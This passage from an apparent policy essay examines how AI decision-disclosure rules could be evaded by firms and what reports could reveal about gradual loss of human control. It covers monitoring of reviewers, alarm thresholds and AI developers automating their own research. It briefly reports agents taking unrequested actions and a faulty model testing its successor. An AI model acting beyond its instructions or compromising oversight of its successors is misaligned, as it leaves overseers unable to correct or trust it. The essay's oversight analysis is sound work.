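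Compliance tracked the headcount that firms declared. Around 25% of firms that declared just under 50 employees had a works council the next year, compared with 60% of those that declared just over. When Askenazy and colleagues sorted the firms by payroll size instead, there was practically no jump at the threshold. Firms that underreported their headcount were evading duties they legally owed, but they ran little risk. A wrong headcount on a tax return carried no tax penalty, and a union looking for companies without a works council could usually see only the published figure.

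New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover companies with more than 50 employees. If the labour department relied on each company's own headcount, a company could understate its size to avoid being covered. State labour departments could instead count employees using the payroll records they already hold for unemployment insurance. But those records would not show agency staff as the company's employees, so a company could still reduce its count by moving people to an agency.

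### Empty posts and renamed decisions

Rules that count dismissals give firms an incentive to wait for employees to leave instead of dismissing them, as Birch could do with its examiners. The federal jobs bill's question about unfilled posts would reveal only some of these departures.

It is simpler to ask how many people at the firm have the authority to decide claims and how many claims the firm settled that year. If attrition took Birch from 40 examiners to 18 while it settled 200,000 claims a year, the figures would show claims per examiner rising from 5,000 to about 11,000. Nobody would have to explain why any particular examiner left. Firms would have to report one or two more figures for each decision role, and there would be some false alarms, because better forms or simpler policies also let examiners settle more claims.

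Birch could also give the examiners new titles and describe their work as "customer support", so that a form about claims examiners no longer covered them. Basing the form on who has authority to approve or refuse claims, instead of on job titles, would prevent this. But firms would then have to check who actually has that authority, because their organisation charts may not show it.

Even when a form covers decisions, the figures depend on what the firm counts as a decision. Suppose Birch's system refuses 20,000 small claims a year. Birch reprograms it to request another document whenever it would have refused, and to close the file if nothing arrives within 14 days. If 12,000 claimants send nothing and the system refuses the other 8,000, Birch can report 8,000 refusals, although the same 20,000 claims go unpaid. The form could close this gap by requiring a count of every claim that ends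 without payment. That count would include people who withdrew because they had found the ring they reported missing, so Birch would need a separate line for them.

### Choosing which cases people see

Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania showed how people can improve a published figure by changing the cases behind it. In the early 1990s, both states began publishing "report cards" on heart bypass death rates, first for each hospital and later for each surgeon. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of risk that the adjustment missed.

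Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill patients had been by their hospital spending in the year before treatment. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% healthier on this measure than the trend elsewhere predicted. Heart attack patients as a whole, whom hospitals could not select in the same way, had not become healthier.

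The selection made the published results look better. Among bypass patients, the one-year death rate fell by about one percentage point. But among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run. They also found a benefit, as more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, and said the long-run effects could be better.

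An insurer could select cases in a similar way. Suppose a law requires Birch to publish the share of refusals that an examiner has read in full. Of its 20,000 refusals, 15,000 concern lapsed policies and take two minutes each to check, while 5,000 concern disputed damage and take 40 minutes each.

| Refusals that examiners read | Examiner time | Published share with full review |
|---|---|---|
| All the lapsed policies | 500 hours | 75% |
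| All the disputed damage | About 3,300 hours | 25% |

Birch would report a figure three times as good for less than a sixth of the work, even though its system alone decided every refusal that needed judgment. Separate figures for each kind of refusal would expose this, but they would lengthen the form, and Birch would still know more than the regulator about which disputes were hard.

### Moving the decision to a vendor

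Birch might instead hire a claims administrator with 30 employees and its own AI system. Birch could then say that none of its own systems decides claims, and the administrator would be too small to report under New York's bill unless it were listed on a stock market. A rule that covers only the systems a firm runs itself would allow this.

Legislators could place the duty to disclose on the firm whose name appears on the decision letter, and require its contractors to supply the figures. Birch would have to add a clause to its contract, which is easy with a small administrator but harder with a large software company that offers every customer the same terms. Only Birch or its contractor should report the decisions, because if both did, the state would count 180,000 claims as 360,000.

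Staff sometimes use AI without their managers' knowledge, which Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) call "shadow adoption" in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*. They had two junior analysts write four research briefs without AI and then revise them with ChatGPT. Managers at a consulting firm rated the briefs, and a random half of the sessions included labels explaining how the analysts had produced them. Managers found it hard to tell which briefs ChatGPT had helped with. When they knew it had helped, they undervalued the analysts' contribution, which gives staff a reason not to disclose their AI use.

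An examiner who pasted claim files into a chatbot and copied out its answers would therefore appear in Birch's report as a human decision-maker, and Birch might believe the report was accurate. An anonymous staff survey would cost little and might reveal the practice. Some examiners would still deny it, especially if sharing claimants' data with a chatbot could get them fired.

### General wording

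When a form asks for a description, a firm can answer truthfully and reveal almost nothing. The statement "AI supports our experienced claims team" would be true of Birch both before and after its system took over nine in ten claims.

Company annual reports suggest how common such answers might become. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, October 2026) analysed 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain, using a language model to find passages about AI and grade how specific each one was. To count as substantive, a passage had to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

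| Year of publication | Reports that mention AI as a risk | Reports with substantive AI risk disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Mentions of AI risk rose by 38.4 percentage points over the five years, but substantive disclosure rose by only 4.0, so about nine-tenths of the growth lacked substantive detail. Few of the vaguer reports were pure boilerplate. In 2025, 78.5% of the reports that mentioned AI risk fell into a middle grade, which Jaworski and Sutton illustrate with the sentence "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations." This names a subject but gives no information about what the company is doing.

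The companies may not have been hiding anything. Some boards may have had no specific controls to describe, and others may have feared that detail would expose them to lawsuits. The grades are also approximate, because only one person checked the model's work, on 474 passages. Still, the study points to a risk in New York's bill, which would let firms decide how much to write about human oversight. If firms filled in that field the way they describe AI risk, the department would receive thousands of answers and learn little.

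Counts are harder to make vague than descriptions, because a firm must either enter the number of claims its system settled or leave a visible gap. But a number alone can still mislead. If a storm doubled the claims that Birch's system handled, it would look as if Birch had handed more decisions over to the system, unless the firm had space to explain the increase.

### Crediting AI with other cuts

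Firms can also exaggerate what AI has done. Rowan, the invented retailer, cut 100 jobs when its sales fell. Of these, 45 were warehouse packing jobs, and their loss had nothing to do with AI. Rowan's chief executive would probably rather tell investors that AI had made the company more efficient than tell them that customers were leaving. Most hiring managers in the survey quoted by a California Assembly committee admitted to emphasising AI for a similar reason.

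A regulator might try to catch firms that hide AI by comparing their layoff notices with what they tell investors. But this check could lead a firm that exaggerates AI's role to investors to repeat the exaggeration in its notice. Rowan could make its two statements agree by blaming AI for all 100 cuts in the notice too, which would add the 45 packers to the official count. The state might then pay to retrain them for a different occupation even though another warehouse nearby was hiring.

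Asking firms for evidence of the handover would limit exaggeration as well as concealment. Rowan could name the system that decides refunds, give its starting date and show that it settled 270,000 requests. It could not give similar evidence for packing parcels. For work that involves no decisions, firms would need another measure, such as the number of forms Alder's handwriting system reads.

Some firms will cut staff because they expect AI to do the work next year. On the day of the layoff, nobody can know whether they are right. The department could ask them 12 months later who or what now does the work, and the answer might be a new system, overworked colleagues or people the firm has since rehired. But it would have to chase firms for answers, and some of them would have closed or merged by then.

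### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known case for disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory, which since 1987 has required American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the inventory, called it a "tremendously successful program", according to a paper in the EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). The same paper cites a survey in which more than half of corporate leaders said pressure from community activists had affected their company's behaviour.

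The size of the real fall and the inventory's role in causing it are both disputed. Factories report their own figures, many of which are estimates, and they don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a set amount. A factory whose use drops just below that amount can go from reporting three tonnes of releases to reporting none, while still releasing almost three tonnes. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that such gaps could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If reported releases had fallen from 100 tonnes to 50, for example, actual releases might have fallen only to 70.

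De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, used air monitors as an independent check on the emissions that factories reported. Large reported drops did not always match the concentrations that the monitors measured. In many kinds of data, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. The monitor readings followed a pattern of this sort, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that some plants had not reported accurate estimates.

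Real reductions may also have had other causes. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) found that oil refineries had become substantially cleaner, but that much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants. The inventory probably helped mainly because state and local governments used its data to regulate toxic releases more strictly. Refineries are only one industry, but they reported some of the largest reductions.

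A register of AI decisions would need protection against the same errors. If it exempted any type of decision with fewer than 1,000 cases a year, Birch could split 5,000 hail claims into six regional types of about 833 each and report none of them. Fixed definitions of decision types would prevent this. The rules could also require a firm to keep reporting any type it had reported before, even if the number fell to zero, so that readers could tell a real decline from a missing entry. A regulator could compare a sample of firms' figures with their system logs, which would serve the same purpose as the air monitors.

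### Who can use the information

Some scholars think better design cannot fix this kind of law. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010) attribute the failure to the politics that lead legislators to choose disclosure, the incentives of the firms that must disclose and, above all, readers' inability to use what they receive. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

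Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful about disclosure, but *Full Disclosure*, their study of eighteen policies, describes many as ineffective or even counterproductive. In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (2006), Weil, Fung and colleagues argue that a policy works only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the organisations that disclose it. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window does this because diners see it when they choose where to eat, and the owner notices the effect on sales.

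Both camps would probably expect little from a letter telling Birch's claimants that "an automated system may have contributed to this decision". Claimants would receive it after they had bought the policy, it would read much like other fine print, and they could act on it only if they also had a way to appeal. The disagreement matters more for reports to officials. An insurance regulator that already examines how companies handle claims could use Birch's figures to choose which files to open.

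Evidence from environmental law favours reports of that kind. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a California Law Review article that reviews case studies, finds that disclosure rules often fail to change behaviour and that those working through legal mechanisms show the most promise. Bui's refineries fit this pattern. But Schneider and Ben-Shahar's point about politics still applies, because a legislature might pass a reporting law in place of a harder one, such as a right to have a person reconsider a refused claim.

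### When a signature is enough

Employing a nominal reviewer is probably the easiest tactic, and some rules encourage it by exempting from disclosure any decision that a person has signed. Birch would need 36 examiners to read its small claims properly, but only two to sign them all. If an examiner costs $80,000 a year, proper review would cost $2.9 million a year, while signatures alone would cost $160,000.

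The exemption could even leave claimants worse off than no rule. Suppose that before the law, Birch's system decided every small claim alone and the same two examiners checked a random sample. At 20 claims a day each, they would read about 10,000 a year in full. When they found a recurring fault, such as a misread clause about roof damage, Birch could correct the system and reopen the other claims it had affected. After the law, the examiners would glance at 180,000 claims and read almost none. They would be less likely to find the fault, and Birch could tell anyone who complained that an examiner had approved the refusal.

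Birch's handover would also not appear in the public figures, because all 180,000 decisions would count as human. If many insurers did the same, the state could record a rise in human decision-making while examiners did less of it.

A better rule would make firms report both signed and unsigned decisions, in separate columns, with the number of reviewers and the time they spent. The main drawback is that firms whose staff review every case properly would also have to file. Cofone and Strandburg, writing on algorithmic secrecy, suggest limiting this kind of burden by requiring operators to explain warning signs in their systems' errors or disclose more. The number of cases per reviewer could serve as the warning sign here. A firm would file only the basic figures if its examiners each approved 20 claims a day, but would also have to produce its logs if they each approved 360. Birch would then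 gain nothing from the extra signatures and could leave its two examiners checking their sample.

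## What the reports could show about loss of human control

If every insurer honestly reported whether people or AI decided its claims, a legislator could add up the figures and track the fall in people's share of those decisions. The figures alone would not show whether the fall was dangerous, because people have handed work to machines before and kept control of the results. The legislator would also need an explanation of how handovers that were each sensible could together lead to a loss of human control.

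### How small handovers could add up

Jan Kulveit and colleagues offer such an account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They begin by arguing that institutions serve people partly because people vote, sue and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs staff. This need gives ordinary people influence beyond their formal rights. If Birch, the fictional insurer, had told its 40 examiners to refuse valid claims for roof damage, some would have objected or resigned, and the company could not have run without them.

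AI weakens the influence examiners had when Birch needed them to decide small claims. Birch can now treat these claims differently by changing a setting, without any examiner's agreement. Competition then pushes other companies to replace their examiners too. Proper human review of Birch's small claims would cost about $2.9 million a year, so a rival that kept its examiners on principle would have to charge more or earn less.

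Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising. People who grow up with automated decisions may stop expecting people to make them. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to please its workers. Where an institution's goals already differ from what people want, AI systems may pursue those goals more aggressively than human staff did. Humans could then lose influence in an effectively irreversible way, without any AI system having seized power.

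Reports on decision roles would cover only part of the loss of human control. They would show AI replacing human judgment, and if most insurers automated within a year or two of one another, that would be a hint of competitive pressure. They would contain nothing about culture or the tax base. A falling human share of these roles would not establish that people had lost control, because that depends on their being unable to reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats dependence, temporary delegation and a passing interruption of control as insufficient for disempowerment, which requires that people permanently lose the ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements behind them.

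### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this account only makes things worse. In the account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against new technologies or changed their course. He expects conflict over AI to slow, divert or reverse some of the trends. He also points out that people react to what they believe about a technology, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a sound bank. A published figure on automated decisions could set off a similar reaction. If people read that AI settles nine in ten small claims, they might start a useful campaign for human review, or panic about a harmless change.

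His objection makes the outcome harder to predict but doesn't show that it would be safe. He himself thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major disruption before the technology arrives.

A second reply concerns the speed of change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) set out the position of a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by progress in AI's capabilities. They value institutions as a source of stability but want them seriously reformed. They also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

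If AI takes over decisions slowly, annual reports could come soon enough to help, since an industry that takes ten years to hand over its decisions would appear in ten sets of figures. But a slow change can still be hard to reverse, and Kulveit and colleagues' claim about where the incentives lead could be true at any speed. The most important disagreement is over whether institutions will still be able to correct course after they have come to depend on AI.

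*AI as Social Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, argues that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If organisations still need people, those people will keep at least some of the influence that comes from being needed.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which institutions can protect a weaker party from a stronger AI by making conflict harmful to the AI. These institutions last only while that harm is large compared with what the AI can produce. Laws could protect people for longer if someone still enforced them, but then people's safety would depend on the enforcer. The model includes no data on how real institutions have behaved, so it describes one way protection could fail but doesn't show that it will.

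Expert opinion does not settle the matter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, includes loss of human agency among its risks. One anonymous participant gave a 10% chance of catastrophe on current trends and 5% with practical safeguards, reasoning that cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. A disclosure report on insurance claims could not confirm or refute this one person's judgment.

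### What a useful report would measure

According to *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study from the RAND research institute, there are no widely accepted measures of this erosion. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and the state. Firms could add more specific information by reporting four measures for each decision role.

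**Decisions without effective human review.** The state would first have to define which decisions are consequential, for example those that affect a person's job, home or medical care, or involve more than $1,000. It would then need a test of whether human review is effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe, counting any harm the reviewers themselves cause. The rate at which reviewers override the system means little on its own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, compares it with the system's measured error rate, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also reading individual cases.

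Counting final decisions would also miss some of AI's influence. Moon and Boudreaux use the idea of a decisive coalition, a group whose members settle the outcome whenever they agree. Suppose three loan officers decide applications by majority vote, so any two of them form a decisive coalition. At first, all three possible pairs are human. If an AI system replaces one officer, only one of the three pairs is entirely human. If a second system replaces another officer, the two systems can outvote the remaining person. That person still votes on every loan, so a lender required to report only whether a human takes part would give the same answer in all three cases.

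Moon and Boudreaux also describe agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach human decision-makers. An AI system that shows a recruiter 20 of 500 applicants has already made most of the decisions, even if the recruiter reads all 20 carefully. A form should therefore include the number of cases and options that a system removes before anyone sees them.

The reports could show whether people can reverse the AI's decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that the number of appeals is a poor measure of this, because people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences. It suggests also looking at how long appeals take, how often they succeed and whether a different person re-examines the case. Successful appeals show that individuals can get a decision changed, but not that the company could stop using the system.

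The reports could show whether people could still do the work. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Birch's 40 examiners can judge 800 claims a day, which is all the claims it receives. If Birch did not replace examiners who left, the 18 remaining after five years could judge 360 a day, or 45%, provided they had kept their skills. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without the machine. Birch could switch off its system for one day each quarter and compare the examiners' speed and accuracy with earlier results.

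**Dependence on a few suppliers.** A participant in the survey of specialists described a future in which people delegate more and more decisions to tools from the two leading AI companies, giving those companies more influence. A regulator could detect the early stages of this if the reports named suppliers. For example, if eight of a state's ten insurers ran their claims systems on one company's model, a single fault could affect most claimants, and no insurer would learn from its own records that the others used the same model.

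Existing and proposed forms collect some of this information.

| Measurement | Nearest information on existing or proposed forms |
|---|---|
| Decisions without effective review | Canada: full or partial automation, and the share of clients affected. New York's AI Labor Information Act: "any human oversight" |
| Reversibility | Canada: impact levels that depend partly on whether the effects on people are reversible. EU, from December 2027: what will happen if something goes wrong |
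| Ability to do the work | Federal jobs bill: how many people the employer is retraining because of AI, but not whether anyone could still do the old work |
| Dependence on suppliers | California's SB 951: the type of system, without the supplier's name |

New York's proposed automation displacement protection act would improve on the last row. According to National Law Review, it would require an employer to identify the vendor and describe the tasks it will automate. But it would apply only when automation eliminates a large share of jobs or hours, so the state would learn nothing about the suppliers of companies such as Birch.

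### What 162 empty boxes prove

A reporting system can also record no cases. On New York's layoff notices, for example, none of 162 employers ticked the box for technology. Basic statistics can show how much to conclude from such a result.

If each employer had the same chance, *p*, of ticking the box, independently of the others, the chance that all 162 would leave it empty would be (1 − *p*)¹⁶². This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.8% and is lower for any higher *p*, so 1.8% is the 95% upper limit on the chance that an employer ticks the box.

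The limit does not apply to the chance that AI caused layoffs. An employer ticks the box only if AI contributed to its layoffs and it admits this, so, if false confessions are rare:

*p* = share of employers with AI-related layoffs × share of those employers that admit it

Dividing 1.8% by a guess at the first share gives an upper limit on the second.

| If this share of the 162 had AI-related layoffs | That would be | At most this share admitted it |
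|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81 employers | 4% |
| 20% | About 32 | 9% |
| 5% | About 8 | 37% |
| 2% | About 3 | 92% |
| 1% | 1 or 2 | No useful limit |

The data cannot show whether many employers cut jobs because of AI and nearly all of them kept quiet about it, or almost none did and all of them answered honestly. For example, 20% of employers could have had AI-related layoffs and 2% of those admitted it, or 1% could have had them and 40% of those admitted it. In both cases *p*, the chance that an employer ticks the box, is 0.4%, and the chance of seeing no ticks at all is 52%.

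The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- *The answers are independent.* If 40 law firms had written all the notices and each gave every client the same advice, there would be only 40 independent answers. The upper limit would rise from 1.8% to 7.2%, and the 9% in the table to 36%.
- *Each employer counts once.* Using all 750 notices would lower the limit to 0.4%, but an employer that leaves the box empty five times has probably made one decision.
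- *An empty box means no.* If half the employers took the question to be optional and skipped it, only 81 answered, and the limit is 3.6%.
- *The 162 resemble the employers of interest.* They all made large layoffs in 2025 or early 2026, so their answers are poor evidence about small employers or later layoffs.

Employers don't all need to have the same chance of saying yes. If their chances differ, the limit applies to the average.

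New York could separate the two explanations by investigating a random 50 of the 162. If AI had contributed to layoffs at 10 of them, the true share would be roughly 20%, and the empty boxes would be evidence of concealment or confusion. If it had contributed at none, the empty boxes would be much more likely to be accurate. A state that collected reports on decisions would need a similar check before it was reassured by a year in which every insurer reported no change.

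### Faster sources of warning

The US Census Bureau already surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% used AI between 21 September and 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in early November 2025. The bureau published the newer figure on 22 October, 18 days after the period ended. If Governor Hochul signs the bill, New York's annual report would come out about six months after the end of the year it covers.

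The survey also asks businesses about their plans, which gives some advance notice. At the start of 2025, about 9% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use at the end of June matched this. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that use was about 18% in April and that businesses' plans implied 22% by the autumn. The actual figure was higher, so the plans correctly predicted growth but underestimated it.

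The survey is much less informative about control. Its latest AI supplement covered 15 business functions, along with changes in training and workflow, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among businesses that use AI, 66% said it only helped with tasks and did not replace any. Of those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Birch could truthfully say it had replaced only a small number, since deciding small claims is one of an insurer's many tasks.

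Questions about employment are even less informative about who decides. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of businesses said that AI had increased their employment in the previous six months, 2.0% said that it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). If New York's 162 employers had resembled these businesses, about three would have had a reason to tick the box, and no ticks at all would have been only mildly surprising even if every employer had answered honestly. But employers that have just made large layoffs are not typical businesses, and AI may well have contributed to a larger share of their cuts.

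*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, though, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. Some of the effect may come through reduced hiring, which would not show up in layoff notices. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, describes few layoffs but less hiring.

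Surveys also have weaknesses. Only about 10% of businesses responded during the Census supplement. If, for example, 2% of respondents had lost jobs to AI but 4% of non-respondents had, the true share would be 3.8%. Results also depend on the question asked. TechInformed compares three estimates: the Census estimate that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, one that 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and one that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three can be correct, because large firms adopt more AI and staff use tools that their managers don't report.

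Changes in wording also interrupt the trend. In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its main question from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, and the measured rate of AI use jumped. On 19 October 2026, an executive order led it to change the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wonders whether the new wording will affect the answers. A register meant to detect slow change over ten years would need protection from such changes, or at least a period in which some firms answered the old question and some the new.

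AI providers can observe use directly. The Anthropic Economic Index distinguishes people who delegate work to the company's model, Claude, from those who collaborate with it. In early December 2026, its web page listed 26 June as its last update. A February Anthropic study of AI agents, as summarised by the software company Cosmic, found that 73% of the agents' actions through software tools appeared to have a human in the loop and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Half of those actions were in software engineering and 4% were in finance and accounting. A provider can see that someone clicked to approve an action but usually not whether they understood it. The 0.8% figure also does not show whether an organisation could do without the agents, because a million refunds may each be reversible even if no staff remain to review them.

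*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for loss of control in individual conversations with AI assistants. It found people treating the assistant as an authority and apparently using its scripts word for word in personal decisions. Among conversations that users rated, those with the potential for such harm became more common over time, but the cause is uncertain, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The study concerns personal choices, so it cannot show whether an insurer's staff still decide claims.

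Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, so they would miss a system that quietly took over a decision role and worked as intended. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for. A rising count of such episodes could mean that agents misbehave more, that companies use more of them or that investigators search harder.

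| Source | How soon it reports | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | About 18 days | Frequent and national | Does not show who decides |
| Executive survey | Months, but with expectations for the next three years | Looks ahead | Relies on executives' estimates |
| Providers' usage data | Months | Records of actual use | One provider's customers; little about the quality of review |
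| Incident reports | After a failure | Concrete cases | Misses handovers that cause no visible failure |
| Annual decision reports, if a state required them | 6 to 18 months after the event | Figures for each decision role, which inspectors can check | Slow, and firms may conceal or miscount |

A state could use frequent surveys to decide when to request detailed logs. The Census Bureau might ask businesses every quarter whether AI now makes a type of decision that an employee made a year earlier. If many more lenders suddenly answered yes, a regulator could request their logs at once instead of waiting for the annual reports.

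### False alarms

Many handovers to AI leave people better off. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. If a claims system pays valid claims in an hour and makes fewer mistakes than the tired examiners it replaced, a fall in the share of decisions made by humans is good for claimants, provided that someone can still correct the system.

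*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post about proposed indicators, argues that people would not necessarily be disempowered even if everyone used AI to write all their code. It recommends also interviewing the people involved and testing reviewers with planted cases. A commenter replied that planted cases mostly test for failures someone has foreseen, and that a reviewer who spots a problem may still do nothing because the employer fears liability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

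The share of decisions that AI makes can therefore rank companies in the wrong order. When Birch first automated nine in ten claims, it still had 40 examiners who could have taken them all back the next day. Hazel, another invented insurer, automated only six in ten but has lost more control, because it then dismissed everyone who knew how to judge those claims and signed a long contract with the only supplier that could run its system.

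Any alarm threshold will be wrong about some companies. Suppose 1,000 companies file reports and 20 of them can no longer return their decisions to staff. An alarm for every company that automates more than 80% of its decisions might flag 200 companies, including 15 of the 20. If the alarm also required a failed test of whether staff could resume the work, it might flag only 30 companies, including 12 of the 20. Inspectors would waste far less time on false alarms, but they would miss eight companies instead of five. Missing a company is worse when its decisions are hard to undo, so a regulator might accept more false alarms about companies that decide who gets surgery than about companies that decide who gets a refund.

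Reports can also give false reassurance if firms measure control only once. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI adviser gains power as its user stops questioning it, and that the adviser's own answers contribute to this. A test at launch would measure the user's reliance before it had grown. Birch's examiners might override 5% of a new system's proposals in the first month and 0.2% two years later. Only repeated tests with planted errors would show whether the system had improved or the examiners had become less careful.

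### Who would act on a warning

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides society's possible responses into avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against the first harm and remedying its effects, and uses loss of control to AI decision-makers as one of its examples. In insurance, a state could avoid some of the risk by barring AI systems from refusing certain claims on their own. An insurer could defend claimants by keeping trained examiners in reserve, and could remedy a fault by reopening the claims it had affected. Different people would have to take each step, so a warning needs to reach the people who can act on it.

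| Level | Possible warning | Who could act | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Reviewers miss more than half of planted errors | The company, or its regulator if it does nothing | Let the system decide fewer cases until reviewers pass |
| One industry | Staff could take back fewer than half of decisions, or most firms share one supplier | The industry's regulator | Regular practice without the system; a second supplier |
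| Several industries | The same measures worsen in insurance, lending and hiring together | The governor and legislature | Minimum levels of human participation; a right to human review |

The thresholds in the table are illustrations. A state should choose its own before the figures arrive, while nobody knows which companies will exceed them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly recommends setting concrete failure thresholds for withdrawing a system and naming a person responsible for its safety. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum human participation in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. A minimum based on headcount alone would encourage nominal review, so it would also have to give reviewers the time and authority to decide.

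A threshold also has to allow for old data. Suppose a regulator wants Birch to keep at least 20 examiners, enough to take back half its claims. Birch loses 15% of its examiners a year and reports its headcount each December, and the state publishes the figure the following June. Just before the next publication, the newest public figure is almost 18 months old, and the real headcount may be 22% lower. The regulator would therefore have to act when the published figure fell to about 26, or earlier if new examiners took a year to train.

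The agency that receives a report may lack the power to respond. New York's labour department would collect the reports under the AI Labor Information Act, but the Department of Financial Services supervises insurers. Unless the law let the two departments share company-level figures, the officials who could order Birch to lower its limit for automatic decisions would see only totals. Someone would also have to compare figures across industries to spot a warning that appears in several at once, and no single industry's regulator has that job.

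Officials may also hesitate. Parekh described governments in September 2026 as mostly debating, drafting and waiting while AI moved faster. Legislators could reduce the delay by attaching automatic consequences to some warnings. For example, a company that failed two tests of its reviewers in a row might have to send a sample of its refusals to outside examiners, even without an official's order.

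Finally, the agencies that read the reports may come to rely on AI themselves. A labour department with 10,000 forms and two inspectors would have good reason to let an AI system choose which companies to investigate. If the inspectors opened only the files the system selected, it would control the agenda for the state's oversight of AI. The department could guard against this by choosing some files at random and by disclosing which of its own decision roles AI has taken over, on the same form it requires from companies.

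## Reports by AI developers on their own use of AI

An agency that lets AI choose its inspections gives up some of its control over AI. AI developers face a greater version of this risk because they use current systems to develop the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves".

A claimant whom Birch's system wrongly refuses can complain, but mistakes in AI research may harm nobody outside the company until much later. Suppose an AI system misreads the results of a safety test, and nobody on the staff understands the test well enough to notice. The mistake may leave a fault in the next model, which may then help to test its own successor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) warns that such faults may be undetectable, and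 that removing them can require retraining the model.

Job figures would give little warning that AI is taking over decisions at a company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that human researchers will become more valuable until AI can do the whole job. A company could therefore hire more researchers while giving AI more of the decisions.

### Doing the work and approving it

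AI developers make at least five kinds of decisions that matter to people outside the organization. In each, AI can do the work while a person still makes the final decision.

| Decision | Doing the work | Settling the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Which experiments to run | Proposing and ranking ideas | Choosing which ideas get computing time |
| Which code to use | Writing and testing changes | Approving the changes |
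| What a result means | Analysing the data | Deciding to build on the result |
| Whether a new model is safe enough | Running tests and grading the answers | Accepting the safety assessment |
| Whether to train or release a model | Drafting the case for it | Giving the order |

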